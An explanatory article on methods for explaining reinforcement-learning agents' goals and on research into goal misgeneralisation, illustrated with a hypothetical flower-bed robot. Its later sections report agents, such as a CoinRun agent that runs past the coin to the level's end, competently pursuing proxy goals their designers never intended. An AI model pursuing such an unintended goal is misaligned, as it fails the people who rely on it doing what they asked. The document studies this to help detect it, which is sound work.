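The first robot expects a 60 per cent chance of getting stuck for good on the first bed cell, so it goes round mainly because getting stuck would stop it from reaching the door. The second expects to miss the turn six times in ten and then need 11 steps. The short cut would therefore save it hardly any time, and the ordinary flower penalty is enough to make it go round. The third trained for a while under a harsher penalty and has seldom tried the bed since the designers lowered that penalty. All three walk the same path in this garden, so fitting reward weights to their behaviour would give the same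 result for each.

The columns cover only what the reward function scores. If the robot prefers smooth paving, which the designers never scored, no column will show this preference, and it could appear only as an unexplained error in one of the other three. Many agents also choose their actions with a separate policy network and use value estimates only to train it, so the estimates can be accurate while the policy still follows an old habit.

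The estimates also have to come from training. An investigator with a trained robot and a simulator could force the robot onto the short route, add up the rewards, and get 10, −4 and −2. Those figures correctly describe the rewards the route gives in the garden, but the robot turned left because it expected different ones.

### Recording the future the agent expects

Yau and colleagues keep a fuller record of those expectations, partly because people explain one another this way. They cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. Their record is a belief map, written H(s, a). It lists how often the agent expects to visit each state, and take each action there, after it takes action a in state s. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. The agent builds the map while it learns its values, using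 two updates of the same form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a\* is the action with the highest value in s′, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. The first update accumulates expected rewards and the second expected visits.

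Because the updates match, the value Q can be calculated exactly from the map H and the rewards. If both Q and H start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, then multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives Q(s, a) at every stage of training. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction. The equality holds at the start because everything is zero, and each update preserves it by mixing old and new entries in the same proportions in Q and in H.

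For the robot that expects soil to trap it, the map for the short route would contain 2.8 expected steps, 1.4 visits to bed cells and 0.4 arrivals at the door, giving an expected reward of 0.4 × 10 − 2.8 − 1.4 = −0.2. The map also shows where each visit would occur, so the designers would see that the robot expects its route will most likely end at the first bed cell. For the robot that expects to miss the turn, the map would show one expected arrival at the door and visits scattered beyond the corner.

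Yau and colleagues compared the maps of a well-trained blackjack agent with those of one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experience. With 7 points against a dealer's 5, the second agent's map gave a higher probability of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped drawing early. An observer who saw only its play might have inferred a dislike of risk rather than a false belief. In a taxi simulation, they compared the maps for the best and second-best actions. At one point the maps showed two different routes that were equally good, and at another they showed that the second-best action would have left the car where it was.

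Yau and colleagues prove that, in general, such a map can't be recovered from a trained agent's values alone, using an example with two moves. From the start, one action leads to state s₁ and the other to s₂, with no reward yet. At s₁ the first action earns 2 and the second earns 1, and at s₂ these rewards are swapped. The best return is 2 whichever way the agent begins, so an agent that expects to pass through s₁ and one that expects to pass through s₂ both give the start a value of 2. Any method that works only from that value must give the same answer for both agents, so it is wrong about at least one of them. In a longer chain of such choices, even more futures share each value.

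How much this rules out depends on what else the investigator has. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method can produce these explanations after training, but their proof concerns value estimates. In the two-move example, someone with the full table of values and a simulator could try each action, follow the highest values from there, and list the resulting states. This would show the actual consequences of each action, which match the agent's expectations only if it learned from accurate and representative experience. The cautious blackjack agent did not. The first two robots in the table have the same −0.2 for different reasons, and simulating the real garden would reveal neither.

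Even a competent agent's expectations can differ from its simulated future. Yau and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart using only coarsely rounded readings of position and speed. Repeated runs from the same start were identical, but the agent's map of what it expected was spread over many possible futures, because the agent could not tell that start from others nearby.

The map no longer matches the value exactly when the agent uses a deep neural network, because such networks start from random settings. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to approximate the map and found the result informative, but they warn that it could attribute the wrong intention to the agent. The maps also work best in worlds small enough to take in at a glance. For larger worlds, Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to concepts people already use, such as a pinned piece in chess.

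Their term "intended outcome" slightly overstates what the map contains. A robot that takes the short route expects both to crush flowers and to reach the door, so both events appear in its map. Only their rewards indicate which one the robot intends.

### Counting what usually follows

A policy graph can be built without access to the agent's training. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) translates each recorded state into a short, readable description, such as "holding an onion, pot empty". Each description becomes a point in the graph. The arrows between points are labelled with probabilities, calculated by counting how often the agent took each action at each point and what happened next.

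A person then proposes something the agent might be after, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call a desire. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil it there. For serving soup, the states are those in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving area, and the action is handing it over. The agent's intention to fulfil d from state s is the probability that it will go on to do so:

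I_d(s) = Σ P(a_d | last state of q) × P(q)

The sum runs over every sequence q that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. P(q) is the product of the probabilities of the actions and transitions in q.

In the garden, the desire might be to go through the door without having stepped on a flower. If the robot takes the long route nine times in ten, the intention I_d is 0.9 at the start. It rises to 1 once the robot is on the long route and falls to 0 once it is on the short one. The method explains the left turn by comparing I_d before and after it. The turn raises I_d from 0.9 to 1, so the explanation is that turning left furthers the desire.

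The user also sets a commitment threshold C and ignores any intention weaker than C. In ten runs the robot makes 94 decisions: 10 at the start, 81 further along the long route and 3 further along the short one. The table shows how two values of C affect these decisions.

| Threshold C | Decisions with an attributed intention (interpretability) | Average chance that the intention comes true (reliability) |
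|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 100% |

The stricter threshold makes every attribution of intention certain, but it leaves none at the start, so the turn the designers asked about has no explanation.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in pots, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. They counted transitions over 1,500 episodes and proposed desires such as starting a pot, adding to one and serving. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), a longer account, reports the results at a threshold of 0.5. One agent had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, with a 91 per cent chance of fulfilling it. Agents that specialised in serving in a cramped kitchen had one only about 15 per cent of the time, because they mostly seemed to be idle. An agent that acted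 at random also had a high chance of fulfilling its attributed intentions, but it had them less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A high chance of fulfilment therefore means little without a figure for how often the agent has an attributed intention.

The graph can also help identify behaviour that needs explaining. One agent holding a dish at a finished pot had only a 50.5 per cent chance of going on to serve. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues traced this to its partner, which often picked up a dish too and then could not cook while holding it. The first agent often gave way and let the partner serve. In another run, an agent carrying soup stopped before delivering it and kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while holding soup.

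Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat desires as hypotheses. A low probability counts against a desire, but a high probability is much weaker evidence for it, because any event that reliably follows from the agent's actions will have a high probability, whether or not the agent wants it. Suppose the long route crosses some smooth paving. The desire to step onto the paving also has an intention of 0.9 at the start, which rises to 1 when the robot turns left, so the graph supports it exactly as strongly as the desire to spare the flowers.

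The counts also cover only actions the agent has been recorded taking. If the robot had never taken the short route, the graph would contain no arrow for it and could not show what that route would have led to. *Intention-aware policy graphs* attributes this limit to the lack of a causal model that covers unrecorded actions.

### Naming recurring behaviours, and removing them

People have to write the descriptions and desires for a policy graph in advance, whereas clustering methods look for patterns in the trajectories, which people then name.

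Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to compress sequences of states and actions into a small set of codes and predict what comes next from those codes. They link the codes in a graph, using how often one follows another and how far apart they are, and cut the graph into clusters, each of which they treat as a behaviour. In a grid world with lava and two goals, they found 12 clusters, which they gave names such as "crossing lava", "approaching goals" and "stuck at wall". To explain an action, they train a separate model to imitate the segments in each cluster, and attribute the action to the cluster whose model comes closest to reproducing it.

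Some clusters were hard to name, even though Rishav and colleagues had tuned the method to produce interpretable ones. Several contained little more than general exploration, because the agents that generated the data were only partly trained. When a name does fit, it places an action within a larger routine. Designers who learn that the robot's left turn belongs to a cluster called "skirting the bed" can tell that the turn wasn't an isolated mistake, but they still don't know why the robot has that routine.

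Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, test which patterns of movement produce an agent's trade-off between two objectives by removing a pattern and measuring what changes. The agent receives the desired weights for the objectives as an input, so nobody has to infer them. For each set of weights, *TREX* records 25 runs, cuts them into overlapping 20-step pieces and clusters the pieces. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the pieces and another copy for each cluster, with that cluster left out.

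One of their agents controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns one score for speed and another for saving energy. With the two weighted equally, the copies scored as follows:

| Pieces in the training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

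Videos of cluster 0 showed small, slow hops, so it makes sense that a copy trained without them ran 34 per cent faster and saved less energy. Cluster 2 contained long, fast strides, and leaving it out had the opposite effect. Cluster 1 fits this pattern less well, because Rajapakse and colleagues describe its movements as long and fast too, yet the copy trained without them was faster than the copy trained with them.

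Other settings gave less to interpret. When speed had three times the weight of energy, leaving out any one of six clusters changed neither score by more than 5 per cent. A four-legged robot had two scores, one for distance in each of two perpendicular directions. When these had equal weight, leaving out its diagonal movement lowered both by 13 to 14 per cent. Rajapakse and colleagues considered whether the scores fell only because the remaining data were poor, but concluded from the videos that diagonal movement served both objectives.

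All these results are about copies, which may not behave like the original. The HalfCheetah agent itself scored 1,975 on speed, 11 per cent more than the copy trained on all its pieces. The experiment also explains how a trade-off comes about, but not why the agent makes it. In the garden, it could show that going around the bed saves flowers and uses up steps, but it would show the same thing whether the robot dislikes crushing flowers or expects to get stuck.

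A viewer with little time may prefer a few well-chosen moments to a full set of clusters. Rajapakse and colleagues describe HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's 2018 method for finding important states in an agent's runs and showing the steps around each one. It rates a state as important if the agent's values for the best and worst actions there differ greatly.

Another common measure rates a state as important if the policy strongly prefers some actions to others, but this can miss critical moments. *Intention-aware policy graphs* gives the example of an agent at a traffic light that must never go up on red. On red, it chooses at random between left, right and down. This measure would rate the state as unimportant, although the agent avoids the forbidden action every time. A value gap would pick out the red light, but it might miss the turn that puzzles the flower-bed robot's designers, because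 the robot values its two routes at 0 and −0.2.

### Comparing a run with one that never happened

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, pair a real run with an invented one that starts from the same state. In their example, a car drives straight ahead and receives a reward of 4, while in the invented run it swerves towards the other lane and receives 2. Someone who sees both runs can guess that the reward function penalises swerving, or getting close to the other lane.

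The method explains a reward function, not a policy. Wehner and colleagues designed it for reward functions that a neural network has learned from human behaviour or feedback, which people can't read directly. The flower-bed designers wrote their own formula, so a pair of runs would only show them that it favours the short route, which they already know. The method could help them if they had used inverse reinforcement learning on the robot's runs and obtained a network instead of a list of weights, but the explanation would then be only as good as the inferred reward function.

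A program searches for pairs of runs, one real and one invented, that meet six criteria. The rewards should differ widely, but the runs should be short and otherwise similar. The invented run should be one that a policy trained on the reward function might plausibly produce, and should branch off where the policy strongly favours some actions over others. Each pair should also add something to those the viewer has already seen. One search method builds the invented run step by step, testing many continuations. A simpler method deviates from the real run a few times, then uses the policy to choose the remaining actions.

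Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They used a neural network in place of a human reader. After training on the pairs, the network predicted the rewards for unseen runs more accurately, though still imperfectly. This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward function, but it is weaker evidence that people could extract that information, since a network can work through far more examples than a person would.

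### Do people read agents correctly?

People interpret agents without any of these methods. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, and asked them to think aloud. The researchers drew four themes from 264 separate statements: how the agent made decisions (50 mentions), what it knew (36), its goals (23) and how it learned (18). Together these make up less than half of the statements. Remarks about perception and feelings were among those too rare to form a theme.

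The observers credited the agent with a good deal of thought. One said that it knew which tiles to avoid "because he memorized it", and others described it as weighing options or following a system. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this came from the set-up, because the agent looked like a little person and one question asked what was going on in its brain. People who watched the learning process in short clips made about three times as many statements as people who watched full-length videos.

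At least one observer inferred that the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward did not include safety. Hilpert and colleagues give this as an example of people projecting their own goals onto an agent. But the inference could describe the policy correctly even if it is wrong about the reward. In the standard version of this task, the only reward is at the exit and falling into a hole ends the run, so an agent that learns the task well will keep away from holes. "Safely" is a reasonable description of how it moves. The observer would be mistaken to expect it to avoid dangers that don't affect whether it reaches the exit, and videos of a single task can't show whether it would.

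A second study replaced the lake with a cleaning robot that had to avoid vases, and added a robot arm that pushed medication across a table. This time 34 people learned the reward structure beforehand and answered a question on each of the four themes after each of six clips. Their 816 answers supported the same themes. The result suggests that people explain an agent's behaviour in terms of goals, knowledge and decisions whenever they watch it learn, even if it looks like a machine. It doesn't show that their guesses were correct.

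Controlled experiments have tested whether explanations improve those guesses, with mixed results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups and showed them an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw bars from reward decomposition, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. Saliency maps mark the parts of the scene that most affect the agent's output. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

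Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, asked 120 people to predict what an agent would do in the game StarCraft II. People predicted its actions better after explanations based on a causal model of the game than after two other kinds of explanation. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, found in an experiment that people who saw selected important moments understood the agents better than people who saw moments chosen at random. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases.

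### When a satisfying explanation is false

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues borrow two maxims of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, that an explanation should be clear to the recipient and that it should be true. These aims often conflict. A detailed account of an agent's code would be true but almost useless to most people, while a simple story about its goals might be easy to follow but misleading.

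"It goes round to protect the flowers" is a very clear explanation. It is short, gives the robot a purpose, and fits every detour the designers have seen. If the robot really goes round because it expects soil to trap its wheels, the explanation is false, but people who hear it will still feel that they understand the robot, so the error won't show up in their satisfaction ratings.

Asking people to predict the robot's behaviour is a better test, provided it includes situations where the false explanation leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose the designers give the false explanation to a group of people and ask them where the robot will go in 20 new gardens. In 18 of these, a robot that protects flowers and a robot that fears soil would take the same path, so the group can score 90 per cent. Only the other two gardens, where a ploughed strip with no flowers lies across the short route, can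 show that the explanation is wrong.

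## What do tests in altered simulations show?

A ploughed strip with no flowers is a useful test because soil and flowers occur together in most gardens. When two considerations always occur together, observation cannot show which one the robot is responding to. The flowers and the wall present the same problem in the two gardens used to estimate b. A flower-averse robot with b = 4 and a wall-loving robot with b = 1 behave the same way there, so more runs would not distinguish them.

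The designers can tell the two explanations apart by testing the robot in a garden that never occurred in training. If they remove the wall and keep the flowers, the flower-averse robot still takes the 10-step detour, because crossing has a penalty of 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 and the detour has a penalty of 10. The wall-loving robot now crosses, for a penalty of 6 instead of 10. Keeping the wall and replacing the flowers with gravel is a weaker test. The flower-averse robot crosses, but the wall-loving robot has a penalty of 4 either way and may well cross too.

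Tests in situations unlike those in training ("out of distribution") have given the clearest evidence that an agent can competently pursue something other than what its reward function scored.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. One demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn to play rather than memorise a route.

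The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still clearing the obstacles on the way. The reward function had been correct, but "go to the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same score during training.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent hit the visible coin more often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on it. Saying that the agent ignores the coin is therefore slightly too strong.

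"Go right" and "go to the end wall" had also led to the same behaviour in training. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through, which supports "go right".

The agent's value estimates, which it used only in training, were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Anyone who explained the agent's choices by these estimates would have concluded instead that it was heading for the wall, and predicted that it would stop there.

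In another experiment, the agent moved through a maze containing keys and locked chests. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

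Unlike the right-hand wall, keys were a means to the reward. The agent may have come to pursue them for their own sake, or it may still have expected every key to open a chest. The experiment shows that its behaviour no longer served the reward, but distinguishing between these explanations requires a different kind of test.

### A wrong goal or a lack of skill?

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is still acting in a goal-directed way, because an agent that misses the coin might just be lost in an unfamiliar level. They define goal-directedness by comparing two explanations of the agent's trajectory: that it is pursuing a goal from a list of possible goals, or that it is a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into moves. They calculate the probability of the trajectory under each explanation, averaging over the possible goals or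 the possible rules. If the trajectory is more probable under the goal explanation and the agent still earns little reward, it has misgeneralised its goal.

The definition of goal-directedness was tested on a 20-by-20 grid, with scripted paths instead of trained agents. The calculated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led directly to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random unless it happened on a memorised route. The method is hard to apply to bigger problems because someone has to supply the list of goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

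Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, often with a partner that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a failure of skill. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly around the obstacles and kept following even though it could observe the repeated penalties it received. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

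Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose. Shah, Varma and colleagues provisionally count an agent as capable if it could achieve the goal after a little extra training. To apply this to the tight turn on the short route, the flower-bed designers could copy the robot, reward the copy heavily for taking that route, and see how long it takes to learn the turn. If it learns almost at once, lack of skill is a poor explanation of the detour. If it takes as long as an untrained robot, the detour may be due to lack of skill rather than an odd preference.

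### How training levels affect the goal

The CoinRun agent's goal depended on the mix of training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels, keeping the reward function and network the same, the agent became much better at going for the coin.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small share of such levels may or may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly on it and still score noticeably less than the best possible. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best. In practice, training stops when the average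 score is within some margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at an agent with the wrong goal.

Suppose the flower-bed robot's detour lost 4 points in one practice garden in fifty and nothing in the others. The average loss would be 0.08 points per run, so training could easily have failed to remove the detour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from none to all. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents needed a share of about 10 per cent to learn the intended goal in two of the three environments, including a version of keys and chests. In the third, where a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

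They then used training methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from its usual place, so those levels come up more often. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of levels. Real training methods only approximate this. Agents trained with them usually learned the intended goal from fewer distinguishing levels than random sampling needed, but could fail when such levels were very rare. In keys and chests, one method did worse than random sampling because it estimated regret badly.

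An agent can also learn a goal partway between the intended one and the proxy. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields gave protection but earned no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense throughout. In 200-step tests it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields, although it shifted somewhat towards apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

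### 276 choices between two objects

Each of these experiments found one unintended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured the preferences of many agents and tried to predict them from how each agent was trained.

Brown and Young's agents moved through randomly generated mazes of eight by eight cells. An agent earned 1 for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object. The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then made copies of all 12 agents and trained each copy on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted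 3 million steps.

For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 mazes for every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Training had rewarded the agents only for reaching one object at a time, so they could have chosen erratically between two.

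To reduce these results to one number per object, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which chess players use to rate one another. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If objects A and B have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to choose either. A lead of 200 points gives A a 76 per cent probability of being chosen over B, and a lead of 400 makes A ten times as likely to be chosen as B. "Neither object" is also an option, with its score fixed at zero, so the agent usually leaves alone an object with a negative score.

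Scores can describe an agent's choices only if those choices are roughly consistent. No scores could fit a cycle like the one among the three boxes of ornaments. To test for consistency, the researchers divided each agent's 276 pairings into four groups, fitted the scores to three of them and predicted the choices in the fourth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairings, not counting near-ties. This average covers 298 agents, including another 190 that Brown and Young had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze in at least one stage.

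About one clear preference in ten went against the scores, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. The agents therefore had fairly stable rankings, even of objects they had never seen, which justifies describing them as if they valued some objects more than others.

### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature to estimate how much an agent valued that feature. Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

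Agents trained on one goal and then another still favoured features of the first. One that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross favoured blue objects and diamonds as well as crosses. To check that the first stage was responsible, the researchers compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. The feature scored much higher when it had been part of that goal, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

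Existing values could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. It had little need to learn about crosses, since going to red things already earned the reward. Psychologists have found the same effect in animal conditioning. The order of training therefore mattered when the two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

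### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a four-step method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change those variables.

It begins by turning the latent variables into values. A list φ marks an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks, so a red cross has a 1 for "red" and a 1 for "cross". The value of the object is

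v = φ · Sw,

where w is the list of latent variables and S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how far learning about one feature affects the value of another.

The values then give choice probabilities. If an agent can reach objects A and B, the predicted probability that it goes to A is

P(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1).

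The 1 stands for reaching neither. This is the same noisy-choice assumption as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applied to objects instead of whole trajectories.

Next comes the simulated training. For a stage with a single goal object, let p be the predicted probability of reaching it. The method changes w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

J = p + τh(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

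The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it holds p below 1. The number τ sets the strength of this effect. Brown and Young show that each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ.

The last factor directs the change towards the goal's features. The first factor shrinks to zero as the goal's value v approaches 1/τ, so learning stops there. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this value is about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81 per cent of the time. For a second stage of training, the method starts from the w that the first stage produced.

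A simplified case shows how persistence and blocking arise. Suppose all features are equally salient and don't affect each other, all values start at zero, and each stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1.4.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
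| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

After training on a blue diamond, a red cross is still worth nothing, so the second stage adds 0.7 each to red and cross and doesn't change blue or diamond. After training on a red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.7, so the second stage adds only 0.35 each to red and cross. This raises red to 1.05 and cross to 0.35, which is half of what cross would have gained without the earlier training.

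The last step fits S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in total, to the results. A program runs the simulated training for every agent, compares the predicted choices with the observed ones, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. All 298 agents share these numbers, so the predictions differ between agents only because their training differed.

The fitted strengths also explain why red crosses and red diamonds had such different effects. The strength was 8.9 for "cross", 4.5 for "red" and 3.5 for "diamond". If the values start at zero, training on a red cross therefore attributes about two thirds of the object's value to its shape, while training on a red diamond attributes slightly more than half to its colour.

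### How well do the predictions fit?

Brown and Young measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared their method with versions that ignored the order of the stages or counted only the last stage. They also tested it on kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
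|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Only the last stage counted | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

No method that adds up a separate value for each feature could reach an error below 0.125 on the full data. Latent policy gradients closed 89 per cent of the gap between random guessing and that limit, even though the method predicted the agents' preferences from their training, whereas the limit comes from fitting each agent's choices directly. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, its error rose only slightly, to 0.153.

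The tests on unfamiliar kinds of training are more impressive. A model fitted only to agents with a single goal still predicted agents trained on one goal and then another about twice as well as guessing. The method that counted only the last stage of training did considerably worse, so earlier training matters.

The evidence that order matters is weaker. Ignoring order raised the error on the full data only from 0.151 to 0.153. Brown and Young accept that order explains a fairly small part of the variation and suggest that their method may not fully capture its effects.

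### What a training history can explain

These results explain an agent's preference by showing how it developed. For example, an agent whose latest goal was a red cross heads for blue objects because it first learned to reach a blue diamond, and the second stage of training gave it no reason to stop valuing blue. Agents with a different first goal lack this preference, which supports the explanation. Most of the methods described earlier start from the finished agent's behaviour and cannot provide this kind of explanation.

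If the flower-bed designers suspect that the detour is left over from a heavier flower penalty early in training, they could train a second robot without that penalty and see whether it still takes the detour. They could not directly apply Brown and Young's fitted numbers, which describe how one type of network learns about coloured shapes. To fit their own, they would need many robots with different training histories.

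Brown and Young used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one or two stages of training, and they trained only one agent for each history. Their method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals. The tests measured which object an agent reached, but not how far it would walk to get it. Finding the rate at which agents traded steps for objects would require varying the distances systematically. The ten latent variables predict choices well, but nobody has shown that the network computes anything like them.

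The preference for shape may not carry over even to other mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour.

### Designing a test that can tell explanations apart

A good test changes only one consideration. The choice between the yellow gem and the red line was meant to set colour against shape, but the objects also differed in how visible they were. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the game shrank the picture for the agent, lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Visibility may therefore explain some of the 89 per cent. When they redrew the objects so that both were always visible, most of their agents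 still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the position of either one is a good guide to the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use the paddle to work out where the ball is. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which misleadingly suggests that the agent is following the ball. The researchers made a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so the paddle no longer shows where the ball is, but the ball moves as before.

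A drop in score after a change like this could also mean that the game has become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that make games easier, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road, and tested them on more than 120 people. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, each of which had one variation. Even the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. This rules out difficulty as the general explanation, but it does not show that all these agents had the wrong goal, because an agent that finds the ball by watching the paddle may still be trying to return the ball.

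Tests need to measure an agent's competence separately from its preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach either object, while one moving at random took about 96. They also put an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time on its way to something else. An agent that reaches the gem first in 80 per cent of trials may therefore be pursuing only the gem. The flower-bed designers need similar baselines, such as how often their robot would cross the bed if it could not detect flowers.

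Testing agents with objects that never appeared in training can expose a mistaken description of their goal. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, as if they now cared about shape. This is probably because the agents receive red and green as separate channels, and a screen makes yellow by combining the two. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would also go to a green line, but would barely notice a red one. In a simpler version with black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for a little over half of the variation between agents. "Prefers yellow" and "prefers lines" were therefore both poor descriptions of what many agents were doing.

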